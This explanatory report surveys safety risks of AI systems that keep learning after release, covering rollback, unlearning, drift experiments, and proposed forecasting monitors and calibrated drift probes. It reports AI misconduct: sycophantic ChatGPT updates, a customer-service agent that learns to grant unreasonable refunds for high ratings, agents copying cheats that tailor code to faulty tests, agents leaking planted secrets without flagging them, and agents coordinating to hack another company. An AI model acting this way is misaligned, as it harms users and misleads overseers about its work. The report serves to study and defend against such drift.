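In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) explains that restoring the weights alone does not fully restore the learner. The optimiser state belongs on the list because two models with identical weights but different running averages in the optimiser state will learn differently from the same data. X also found that, for a model with 2.8 billion weights, the training log took up about 4 megabytes and one checkpoint took up 11 gigabytes. At the same rate of about four bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights would need roughly 4 terabytes per checkpoint, or 19 terabytes a day with an update every five hours. Any company with the money to train such a model could afford to keep those checkpoints for some weeks.

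Privacy may be a greater obstacle than cost. A log of conversations contains material that some users will ask the company to delete, and old checkpoints may have been trained on it. X's system stores the text separately and lists only example identifiers in the log, so an operator can delete the text and keep the record of the training run. But X points out that this does not erase the material from backups or older checkpoints.

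### Choosing the point of return

Suppose a model receives an update every five hours, as Cursor's did in March 2026, and the one released at 9 a.m. on Monday makes it flatter its users. The team notices at 9 a.m. on Thursday, 72 hours later. By then the company has released 14 more checkpoints, each built on the faulty one. All 15 are bad, and the last good one dates from 4 a.m. on Monday.

The team does not know this yet. The alarm that prompted the investigation shows when somebody noticed the fault, which may be long after it began. The team therefore needs a test for flattery that it can run on old checkpoints. If the team knows only that the fault began somewhere among those 15, it can test the middle one, discard half the range and repeat. This will find the first bad checkpoint in at most four tests, provided the fault never disappeared and came back.

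Many faults have no such clear beginning, including the one in GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, released in late March and known as GG, was also sycophantic, although OpenAI's shorter account described it as having "more balanced behavior". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained about "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI kept GG because the version before it, though less flattering, was worse at maths, science and coding.

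A team overseeing a model that changes every few hours would often face this choice. If the model had slowly become more flattering over a month, each earlier checkpoint would be slightly more honest but slightly less skilled. No test could determine how far to roll back, so the team would have to decide how much flattery to accept.

### Restoring, replaying and patching

Once the team knows where the fault began, it has three options.

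| Method | What the team does | Good learning since Monday | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore | Puts Monday's 4 a.m. state back into service | Lost | The fault returns if its cause remains |
| Replay | Starts from that state and repeats the later training without the bad data | Partly kept | The later data may be bad too |
| Patch | Keeps the newest model and adds an instruction, a filter or corrective training | Kept | The fault may remain underneath |

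Replay is the most attractive option in theory, and X showed that it can be exact. The experiment on the 2.8-billion-weight model removed a random 5 percent of the training examples from storage and repeated the run. A dummy that had no effect on training took the place of each missing example, so every other example arrived at the same point as before. The result matched a separate reference run in every weight and in the optimiser state. In a smaller model, dropping the examples and closing the gaps produced different weights.

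This precision requires the operator to set up the logging before training starts, save a checkpoint from before the first bad example, and use the same software and hardware settings. X tested the method only on single graphics processors, whereas companies train large models on many at once.

Replay also saves little time when the bad examples are scattered. If m of them fall at random points in a training run, replay must repeat about m/(m + 1) of the run on average, even with a checkpoint saved just before the first one. That is half the run for one bad example and 95 percent for 20. In the 2.8-billion-weight test, the replay took 3,136 seconds and the original run took 3,183. Replay works best for a recent fault confined to a short period. When X removed a block of examples from late in a smaller model's run, the replay covered only 40.8 percent of the steps.

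The fault in the imaginary team's model is recent, but replay has a further difficulty that could not arise in X's experiments, which used fixed sets of text. In live training, users react to whatever the current model has just done. Removing Monday's bad ratings still leaves 14 more batches of reactions to a model that was already flattering people. Some of those reactions praise the flattery, so replaying them could teach the fault again. Even the harmless ones concern answers that the clean model might never have given, and Cursor shortened its cycle partly to avoid training on such outdated data. Replay therefore makes more sense for a narrow fault, such as misuse of one programming tool, than for a change in the model's whole manner.

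Patching is the quickest fix. OpenAI patched ChatGPT on Sunday night by changing its system prompt, which reduced the harm while the company prepared the full rollback. But the patch didn't change the underlying model, and if a model keeps learning, further training can undo a patch. The legal publication Lawfare has warned that biases or behaviours a developer has removed could re-emerge through training during use.

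For most faults, OpenAI's approach of patching first and then restoring would also suit a model that learns constantly, but learning should stop until someone has corrected the reward or the data that caused the fault. The imaginary team would lose three days of progress, but the restored model would immediately start collecting fresh reactions to its own answers. Cursor's published gains from live training were mostly a few percent, so recovering three days of training would rarely justify a complicated replay.

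### What rollback cannot undo

Restoring an earlier version of a model does not undo what the model has already done. An agent may have sent emails, deleted files or written code that a customer has since deployed. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated to hack another company. Restoring an older checkpoint could not have undone that hack.

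A rollback also does not repair harm to people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was in service for only a few days and cannot account for all these cases. One of the people who died had begun discussing suicide with the chatbot in March, before HH was released, and the sycophantic GG remained the default after HH was withdrawn. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that they had lost a friend.

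A developer also can't roll back copies it doesn't control, such as faulty weights that someone has downloaded or memory files that an agent has copied to another machine.

The fault may also have passed to other models, as another fault did in a case that OpenAI investigated. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company found the cause only after GPT-5.4, when it noticed that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin". One of the rewards used to train that personality tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures.

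The habit also grew in answers written without the Nerdy setting, at nearly the same relative rate, and goblins turned up in the material OpenAI used to train GPT-5.5. The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. It had the same habit, so OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning goblins in Codex, its coding tool. Restoring an older version of GPT-5.4 would not have fixed GPT-5.5. The problem was also easier to investigate than a slight loss of honesty would have been, because the investigators could look for a distinctive word.

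### Deleting a note and removing a lesson from the weights

Sometimes a team wants to remove one bad lesson and keep everything else. This is fairly easy if the lesson is in a memory store. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a store made of ordinary files, with a log of which agent and session each memory came from. Developers can return to an earlier version or redact the history. Anthropic's technical documentation page *Versions de mémoire* explains that old versions remain after someone deletes a memory, and that only redaction can alter them. The agent may also have written other notes based on the bad one, but people can use the log to look for them.

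A model's weights don't store what it learned as separate notes that can be deleted. Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of chosen training examples, the forget set, while preserving what the model learned from the rest, the retain set. Ideally, the resulting model would behave as if it had never been trained on the forget set. Retraining from scratch without those examples achieves this but takes far too much computation, so most practical methods adjust the finished model. The simplest is gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the forget set to make the answers in it less likely.

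One difficulty is that the result of unlearning depends on the order in which the model learned things. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) proved this in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* for a simple model, linear regression with more parameters than it needs. They considered two models trained on the same two datasets in opposite orders, and applied the same gradient ascent to both. After t steps, for large enough t, the average squared difference between the models' predictions is at least C(1 + ρ)^(2t), where C and ρ are positive constants. Because this difference grows exponentially, the two models cannot both stay close to the same ideal retrained model.

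Yu and colleagues then tested language models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They trained each model on four datasets in four different orders, then made it unlearn one dataset, a set of safety examples that had taught it to refuse requests. The effect of unlearning on accuracy in school maths varied by more than 20 percent depending on the order. The models were slowest to unlearn what they had learned last. In one model with 8 billion weights, gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of a refusal by 14.9 when the safety examples had come first and by only 2.9 when they had come last. If this holds for live systems, catching a fault early makes it easier to restore an old checkpoint but harder to unlearn the fault. The result covers only methods that work from the data to be unlearned alone, not methods that also use the retained data or prepare for unlearning during training.

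Unlearned material can also come back. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) began with a model that scored 78.9 percent on the forget set, the material it was meant to unlearn. One common method lowered the score to between 66 and 71 percent, depending on its settings. A brief round of training on the forget set then raised it to about 77 percent. Retraining on the same material is a severe test, but training on other data from the same field, or even on unrelated data, also restored it, more slowly. Xu and colleagues conclude that most methods suppress knowledge without erasing it. They found one case of targeted forgetting that seemed permanent and did no wider damage, but they describe that outcome as exceptionally hard to achieve.

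This matters more for a model that keeps learning than for a frozen one, because further training on harmless but related material could restore knowledge that its developer thought was gone. A frozen model doesn't change after unlearning, although studies reviewed in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that people can still extract forgotten material by rephrasing a question or translating it into another language.

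An overseer would also want evidence that the lesson was gone. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, compared eleven unlearning methods on four criteria: how well they removed the chosen material, how much of the model's other ability they preserved, whether outsiders could detect what had been removed, and whether the developer could show that the removal had worked. They tested the last criterion by measuring how much less likely each answer became after unlearning. The drop should be large for the chosen material and close to zero for everything else. No method met all four criteria. Four methods failed only one, which for three of them was preserving the model's other ability.

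Tiwary and colleagues propose a remedy that improves the results of all eleven, though most still lose some ability. It has the original model draft each answer, uses the unlearned model to detect forbidden content, and rejects any draft that contains it. This may satisfy someone who wants a private fact kept out of ChatGPT's answers. But the original model, which learned the fact, is still in use behind a filter, so applying this remedy to a harmful tendency is closer to patching it than removing it.

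Developers can avoid some of these difficulties by preparing for removal before the model learns anything. X describes earlier systems that train separate parts of a model on separate portions of the data, so that a deletion request affects only some of them. A company could do something similar with live learning by storing what the model learns each day in its own small added layer. Removing Monday's layer would then be almost as easy as deleting a note, as long as Tuesday's layer had not been trained on top of it.

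## Experiments on agents that drift as they learn

How much a company should spend on preparing for rollback depends on how often learning makes a system less safe. Since 2025, researchers have tried to measure this by letting an agent learn and then comparing it with the same agent before it learned, or without its memories. In most of these experiments, the agent learns from ordinary work, such as fixing bugs or navigating websites, without anyone attacking it. The researchers then give it harmful requests. A common measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the agent carries out.

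### Four ways for an agent to change itself

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that train their own weights, add to a memory store, make or download tools, or rearrange their workflow (the sequence of steps they use to handle a task).

For the tests on weights, Shao and colleagues used open models with 7 to 70 billion weights that had trained on tasks the models invented themselves. In one method, a single model alternates between setting coding problems and solving them. All these models scored worse on safety tests after this training, even when their self-made data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Data can therefore pass a screen for harmful content and still make a model less safe. The researchers also tested two 7-billion-weight models every 10 steps during a 200-step run and found that safety declined gradually.

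Memory stores can cause a more sudden change. An agent in a simulated customer service job behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then became much less safe by round 60. According to its logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds bring high ratings. This is reward hacking, although nobody had changed the model's weights. Regular tests would probably catch a gradual decline in time, but an agent that learns one bad lesson can cause harm before the next test.

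The largest measured loss of caution through memory came from a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model. The agent worked through a standard set of software bugs for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. When it had access to these strategies, the share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4 to 54.4 percent, and its attack success rate rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent.

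Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 sets of memories in which a shortcut had earned good ratings, and gave them to seven leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one case, a medical agent whose memories showed reassurance earning good ratings told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. On average, the models acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8 percent of cases, and never did so without the memories. The researchers designed the memories to elicit this behavior, so the figure shows how easily such memories can mislead an agent but doesn't measure how often agents would acquire them in real use.

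The tool experiments are weaker evidence of drift. Eight models each received a harmless task that invited them to write a tool, followed by a similar task with a security risk. On average, they handled the second task unsafely in 65.5 percent of cases. But the main results don't compare them with agents that wrote a new tool for the second task, so they don't show that reusing a tool made the agents less safe. In another test, the best of six models refused only 7.28 percent of downloaded projects with hidden malicious code. That rate is worrying, but the models may have been this careless from the start.

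In the workflow experiment, software spent 20 rounds improving how an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B solved coding problems. In the resulting workflow, the agent made three attempts and combined them into a final answer. A reviewer would have seen nothing alarming in this, but the agent's refusals of harmful requests fell from a baseline of 36.3 percent to 5.6 percent. The final step tended to favour the most detailed attempt, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous one.

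*SEABench* (2026), a later set of tests for such agents, criticises Shao and colleagues for comparing overall scores without tracing individual failures to something the agent had learned. Some failures could be due to chance or another cause. Two 2026 studies of memory stores used better controls.

### Memories of harmless work

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on seven models only harmless web and household tasks. The agents saved short lessons from their work and looked up the three most relevant before each new step. The models' weights never changed. On a test of harmful browser tasks, GPT-4o's attack success rate rose from 37 to 51 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 17 to 22 percent.

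A longer prompt can distract a model from its instructions, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length. The rates returned almost to their starting levels, at 38 percent for GPT-4o and 17 percent for Claude, so the content of the lessons was responsible. Lessons from successful work explain how to get things done but almost never when to stop, and an agent that reads them becomes more likely to act. Retrieving more lessons at a time made the agents less safe, even though each lesson was harmless. No model returned to its original level of safety during the experiment, and safety continued to decline in runs of more than 800 steps.

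An agent's work may also get riskier over time, and the resulting violations can be mistaken for drift. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with the mailbox of an employee at Enron, an energy company, in the months before it collapsed. As the emails became more sensitive, violations accumulated both for an agent with a memory store and for one without.

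They therefore saved a copy of an agent's memory after every 200 interactions and tested the agent with each copy on the same 40 requests, without storing those requests in memory. For a request x and a memory built from ℓ interactions, U(x, ℓ) equals 1 if the answer with memory is unsafe, the same model's answer without memory is safe, and the unsafe content can be traced to the memory. Otherwise it equals 0. The average of U over the requests is the rate of violations that memory caused.

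In simulations of a medical practice and a university registrar's office, this rate rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 for memory designs that search widely through old material, but stayed around 0.1 to 0.2 for a design that keeps only recent material. Summaries also caused problems. One agent had condensed two colleagues' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, into a range. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, which appeared in neither original email. Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose requests that had already caused violations in a pilot, so these rates are much higher than an office would see. Randomly chosen requests gave lower rates but the same upward trend.

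The researchers ran a similar test on agents with access to a developer's files, using Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They planted fake passwords and keys, filled the memory with up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless work, then set 20 routine tasks. In all seven combinations of model and software tested, the agents exposed the secrets more often as the memory grew. Haiku got worse fastest and Opus slowest. GPT-5.4 reached a rate of 0.10 in one program and 0.30 in another, so the surrounding software mattered as well as the model. No agent pointed out the problem. Twenty tasks is a small sample, but this is some of the best evidence that harmless memories can make a leading model less careful.

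*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes agents that complete a task in an unsafe way and save the method in memory as a skill, which they can then apply to later tasks.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

When agents share a record of their work, one agent's bad solution can become an example for the others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. Vaid forbade the agents from tailoring their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task.

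When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, each agent could read its teammates' earlier code, labeled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it had not. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, 33 percent of the agents in teams cheated, even though the record was still empty and they had no bad example to follow. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions stating that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Single agents who read that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without that sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

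Rejecting a cheat reduced copying, but most agents still copied a cheat that the record labelled as rejected. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives other agents both permission and a working method, and that rejection removes the permission but leaves the method visible. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might therefore work better, but Vaid has not tested this.

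Warnings worked best before the cheat was marked as accepted in the record. After an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 20 percent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82 percent if it was already marked as accepted. Vaid also planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Without warnings, cheating on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds, while warnings from honest agents kept it to 12 percent.

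The evidence that this creates a lasting habit is much weaker. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. All the models had fixed weights, and Vaid leaves open what would happen if accepted cheats entered a model's training data.

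Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat, which shows that a capable model can avoid copying cheats. However, Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### How harmless training weakens refusals

Further training can weaken a model's caution even when it has nothing to do with safety. Researchers had established this by 2023 and had also found that training on as few as ten examples could compromise a model. More recent work has measured which kinds of training do the most damage.

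Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, taught Llama 2, a model with 7 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests and then trained it on an ordinary task. Attacks on the model succeeded at an average rate of 66.0 percent across three safety tests when the task was 5,000 school maths problems, 46.4 percent when it was code, and 6.2 percent when it was judging whether film reviews were positive. They attribute the loss of safety to catastrophic forgetting.

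Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, looked for the training examples responsible for drift. The size of an example's gradient measures how strongly it pushes the model's weights to change, and it is largest when the model's usual answer is very different from the one in the training data. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on three selections of 3,000 examples from a collection of 15,000 harmless instructions. The attack success rate rose from 2.1 percent to 18.4 percent with the examples with the largest gradients, 12.7 percent with random examples and 5.8 percent with those with mid-sized gradients.

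Their explanation is that a model has seen far more ordinary text than safety training, so it tends to slip back towards its earlier behaviour. Training examples that push the model hard speed this up, especially when they demand a very short answer from a model that safety training has made wordy. The examples that pushed hardest moved the models' output closer to the original model's, which supports the first part of the explanation. The point about short answers fits less well with the results of Alssum and colleagues, whose film-review task required only a simple classification and did the least harm.

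Drift also depends on the training method. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) measured 15 aspects of model behaviour and found the largest and fastest changes when models learned by imitating examples. Reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards caused much smaller changes. This is mildly reassuring about products such as Cursor's Composer, although Composer's live rewards come from users' reactions rather than automatic checks.

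Alssum et al. and Bach et al. used models with 2 to 8 billion weights. Outsiders can add memories to a leading commercial model but can rarely retrain it freely, so the public evidence about the effects of changing weights comes mostly from small, open models. These experiments don't show how quickly a model with a trillion weights would lose its refusals.

### Narrow bad data and broad misbehaviour

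*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes between two failures. In one, a model loses its ability to refuse and helps users who ask for something harmful. In the other, emergent misalignment, a model behaves in misaligned ways even when the user asked for nothing harmful. Emergent misalignment can follow narrow training on bad data, and according to the paper, researchers have found it in models of many families and sizes.

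*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 percent. The researchers chose bad data on purpose, which a company would not do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a case more relevant to continual learning, in which a model learned to game its reward during routine coding training and then became misaligned in ways unrelated to coding. Composer also learned to game its reward, although Cursor reported no wider effects.

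Researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects. The model may have already learned a bad character, among many others, from human writing, and the training may bring it out. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports evidence for this explanation. Blocking one small group of activity patterns inside a model throughout training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking a random group of the same size left it at 27.5 percent. Adding the same patterns to a model that had not had the narrow training made it misbehave. If this holds for other kinds of bad training, a developer could block or watch those patterns while a system learns.

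### Remedies and their costs

Researchers have tested remedies for drift in both memory stores and weights. The percentages in the table come from different models and tests, so they show how much each remedy helped in its own experiment but can't be used to rank the remedies.

| Learning through | Remedy | Tested by | Result | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory store | Telling the agent to use memories for reference only | Shao and colleagues | Attack success fell from 20.6 to 13.1 percent | Refusals recovered only to 66.9 percent |
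| Memory store | Saving examples of refusals | Zhao and colleagues | Attack success rose much less | The agent completed fewer harmless tasks |
| Memory store | Checking retrieved notes before the agent answers | Al-Tawaha and colleagues | The check caught 97 to 98 percent of violations | About half of its alarms were false |
| Weights | Replaying safety examples during training | Alssum and colleagues | Attack success was 0.5 percent instead of 66.0 | Maths accuracy was 22.0 percent instead of 24.8 |
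| Weights | Choosing training examples by gradient | Bach and colleagues | Attack success was 10.2 percent instead of 36.7 in one model, and 18.3 instead of 44.2 in another | Training took 51 percent more computation |
| Weights | Adding safety training afterwards | Shao and colleagues | Safe responses rose from 59.5 to 62.75 percent | The model stayed less safe than it had been originally |

Telling an agent to be careful is easy, but it does little to counter bad memories. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) also found in *MemEvoBench* that fixed instructions were insufficient when agents accumulated misleading feedback. Checking each note as the agent retrieves it looks more promising, because the check can happen before the note does any harm. False alarms need not do much harm either if the agent can answer without the suspicious note.

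For weights, the most effective remedy was a form of replay. Before the new training starts, the developer stores some harmful prompts along with the safe model's raw scores for each possible next word. Training then minimises

L = (error on the new task) + λ · ‖f(x) − z‖²,

where x is a stored prompt, z is the safe model's scores, f(x) is the current model's scores, and λ sets how much the old behaviour counts. The model can learn maths freely as long as it keeps responding to the stored prompts as before. Alssum and colleagues needed only 250 stored examples for 5,000 maths problems.

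The method also worked when a tenth of the new data was harmful, reducing the attack success rate from 76.7 to 2.3 percent. But the model then refused 14.4 percent of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3 percent after ordinary training. A gentler method, which needs no stored safety examples, refused only 3.0 percent of such prompts, but it failed when a fifth of the data was harmful, and attacks succeeded 55.6 percent of the time. A company whose model learns from live users cannot know in advance how much of the data will be harmful, which is a reason to accept some unnecessary refusals.

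*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) found a similar benefit with different models. After training on 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material, attempts to get around the models' refusals succeeded between 20 and 60 percent of the time, up from about 2 percent. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety samples brought the rate back to about 2 percent. The models that had learned good values from the start of their training kept an advantage on tests of values, but their refusals were no more durable than those of the other models.

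Bach and colleagues' method needs no safety examples. It trains only on the fifth of the data whose gradients are closest to the median. Training on a random fifth still gave an attack success rate of 31.1 percent in the first model, so using less data explains only a small part of the improvement. The results varied widely between stages of training, particularly for the second model. In live use, the method could also discard the corrections that users most want the system to learn, since these may be among the examples that would change the model most. The experiment covered only four training tasks in a row, far fewer than the updates a system like Composer could receive in a week.

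Daily character training has even less evidence behind it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests it but reports no measurement of how well it would work. The closest result comes from Shao and colleagues, who gave a model extra safety training after it had trained itself and recovered about three percentage points. Character training might do better if it came after every small update, before much damage accumulated, but it would have to work each time without making the model steadily more reluctant to help.

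## A proposal to forecast where a learning system is heading

The experiments on drift mostly compared an agent before and after learning. A company that has deployed a learning agent would rather know where the learning is heading while there is still time to intervene. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose letting copies of the system learn in simulation before release, recording how they change, and using the records to forecast how the released system will change. They argue for such tests and outline how to build them, but report no experiments.

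### State and behavioural profile

The internal state z(s,t) includes everything in the system that learning can change, but it is a poor target for forecasting. It may contain a trillion numbers, few of which correspond to anything a tester would recognise, and nobody can usefully compare the states of two different systems. Psychologists have the same difficulty with people, so they describe someone by traits, which are fairly stable and apply across many situations, rather than by listing the person's genes and all their past experiences.

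Pacchiardi and colleagues do the same for AI systems. Their behavioural profile, b(s,t), is a short list of scores for the system after turn t of session s. Some scores measure what the system can do (its capabilities), such as planning ahead or helping with chemical synthesis, and others measure what it tends to do (its propensities), such as refusing dangerous requests or telling the truth.

No profile predicts behaviour completely, because the scores are imperfect and the system's answers are partly random. The profile also leaves out particular facts the system has memorised, such as a password, and the tools and permissions it has. An assistant can do much more damage once someone gives it access to a company's bank account, even if its profile hasn't changed.

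### Simulated use, with pauses for testing

The proposed sandbox is a closed environment in which many copies of a system work through long series of sessions, learning as the released product would. Evaluators write some of the inputs, including hostile ones. Simulated users supply others and react to what the system has just done, since in real use its answers affect what people ask next. If the product will choose some of its own tasks, the copies do too.

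At regular intervals, the evaluators pause the copy's learning and measure its capabilities and propensities. The pause should keep the copy from learning to pass the tests, which was Oxford Martin AIGI's worry about continuous testing.

Suppose the developer of CodeBot, the hypothetical coding assistant, ran 1,000 copies through six simulated months of ordinary use. If 40 of them ended up writing malware on request, the developer could estimate that ordinary use produces this behavior about 4 percent of the time. The evaluators would also want to know how easily an attacker could turn a well-behaved copy into one that writes malware, and how far its abilities could grow.

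Even if none of the 1,000 copies went wrong, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. A product that learned separately for each of a million users could then include as many as 3,000 bad copies, even with perfectly realistic simulated users.

The sandbox runs also provide training data for a predictive monitor. Each example combines the system's state at one moment, the interactions that followed and the profile that evaluators measured afterwards. The monitor learns to predict the profile from the state and the interactions, so nobody has to understand how the state produces the behaviour. For CodeBot, it might learn that copies whose users argue with them about refusals in the first few weeks usually stop refusing by the third month.

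The monitor's forecasts should be calibrated, so that events it gives a 10 percent chance happen about 10 percent of the time. The monitor should also raise an alarm when a trajectory becomes hard to predict or when an attacker seems to be steering it. Long-range forecasts are harder because the system's answers affect its later inputs, so the monitor has to predict the users' behaviour as well as the system's. The one working example that Pacchiardi and colleagues cite, by Bigelow and colleagues, predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence accumulates within its context, which falls far short of forecasting months of changes to a model's weights.

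### Small differences and multiple end states

Forecasting works only if nearly identical systems with nearly identical experiences end up nearly alike. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, a small difference d between two states grows to roughly d·e^(λt) after time t, where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast the states separate. Better measurement therefore helps little. If differences doubled every day, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only about ten days.

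Pacchiardi and colleagues think AI systems could be chaotic whether they learn in a conversation, a memory store or the weights. Randomness in the learning process would not remove the problem, since random systems can be just as sensitive to small differences. Users' reactions might dampen those differences or increase them.

A learning system may also have several end states, called attractors. Each has a basin, the set of starting points that lead to it. If all the sandbox copies start in the same basin, they provide no information about the other end states. Testing can also stop too early. Shao and colleagues' customer service agent would have seemed safe to anyone who stopped testing it at round 50, before it began to trade refunds for high ratings. A memory store could keep a system in one basin, because existing notes affect what the system does and therefore which notes it writes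 next. Users can make that basin harder to leave by rewarding the behaviour found there, as some ChatGPT users did with flattery.

Both problems are easier to find than to rule out. One pair of diverging runs proves that a system is sensitive to small differences, and one run that ends somewhere new proves that another end state exists. But no number of good runs proves that the system has neither problem. Attackers can also search for rare inputs that no simulated user would produce, and the system may stay changed long after the attack ends.

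### Designing a more predictable learner

Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to find out how common these problems are in today's systems, and they want developers to choose learning methods that avoid them. They suggest four design remedies.

Contractive updates bring different states closer together. If each update shrinks the difference between two copies by 10 percent, less than 1 percent of it remains after 44 updates on the same data, so a small error in measuring the starting state has little effect on later states. But contraction also erases the effects of old experience, so a strongly contractive system would be predictable partly because it forgot most of what it had learned.

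Developers can also adjust the goals that guide a system's exploration. A system rewarded for novelty reaches regions that testers would otherwise never see, but becomes more sensitive to small differences. Rewarding it for avoiding surprises makes it steadier, but could leave it stuck in a bad end state.

Gated adaptation lets a system accumulate only as much experience as the forecasts can cover. For example, if forecasts are reliable for two weeks, learning could stop then until evaluators had tested the system again. A circuit breaker pauses learning or restores a saved state when the monitor can no longer predict where the system is heading, or when the system approaches a region nobody has tested.

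Gates and circuit breakers look like the most practical of these, because developers could add them to existing learning methods. But a circuit breaker works only if the monitor can detect when its own forecasts have become unreliable. All four remedies are also voluntary, and Pacchiardi and colleagues leave for later work the question of how to require them.

### Objections to the proposal

One objection is that no general-purpose learner can avoid chaos and multiple end states. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that this may be true but say only experiments can settle it. Another objection is that users already build agents that no developer could have tested in advance. The researchers agree, but reply that these agents learn too, so testing trajectories would also help with them.

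Existing output filters will still block plainly harmful text, but a learning system may acquire abilities or habits that they miss or catch too late. Developers also already retrain and attack their models before release to find out how badly they could behave. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish their proposal from these tests, which they say ignore what a particular deployed system will experience.

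Pacchiardi and colleagues respond less convincingly to the last objection, that developers of general systems could test them thoroughly after every learning step, as researchers can with narrow systems. They say this is impossible when a general-purpose system learns separately for each user, but Cursor trained a single model for everyone and tested each new version. Developers may not be able to run complete tests every five hours, but they can run partial tests repeatedly. The value of those tests depends on how small a change they can detect.

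### Calibrated probes

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan of Stanford University compares a drift test to a laboratory scale. Before trusting a scale, a laboratory weighs the same object twice, checks the scale against known weights, and states the smallest difference it can detect.

Kaplan's version uses probes, which are questions designed to reveal a tendency. Thirty test self-interest, such as whether the model would take more access than its task needs, and 30 test whether it accepts human oversight. Each comes in six wordings. Another 35 probes are harmful requests. To check the test's consistency, Kaplan had each model answer everything twice. Across 40 versions and settings, the two sets of self-interest answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The difference looked statistically significant in two cases, the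 number expected by chance. In place of known weights, Kaplan trained two small open models on medical advice, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from zero to 100 percent.

The smallest change the test could reliably detect was about 3 points for a model that nearly always gave the good answer, and 6.5 to 11 points for models whose answers varied more. For the harmful requests it was 11 to 23 points, so a substantial loss of caution could go unnoticed. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. A better AI judge would barely help, because most of the noise came from the models' own randomness. The judge doesn't need to be more capable than the model, as long as it makes the same errors when scoring both versions.

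A preliminary run tested seven tendencies with 282 probes. Training on entirely harmful advice lowered the self-interest score by about 18 points and acceptance of oversight by about 16, though the latter result was borderline. When Kaplan repeated the self-interest test with new questions, the score fell by 12 points. The overall share of good answers fell by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, so the harm would not have been visible from the overall score alone.

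### The share of outcomes that change

A simpler measure comes from Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for judging whole AI systems in use. Let g_t(x) be the type of outcome that version t chooses for request x, such as answering, declining, passing the case to a person or authorising an action. The drift statistic is

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)],

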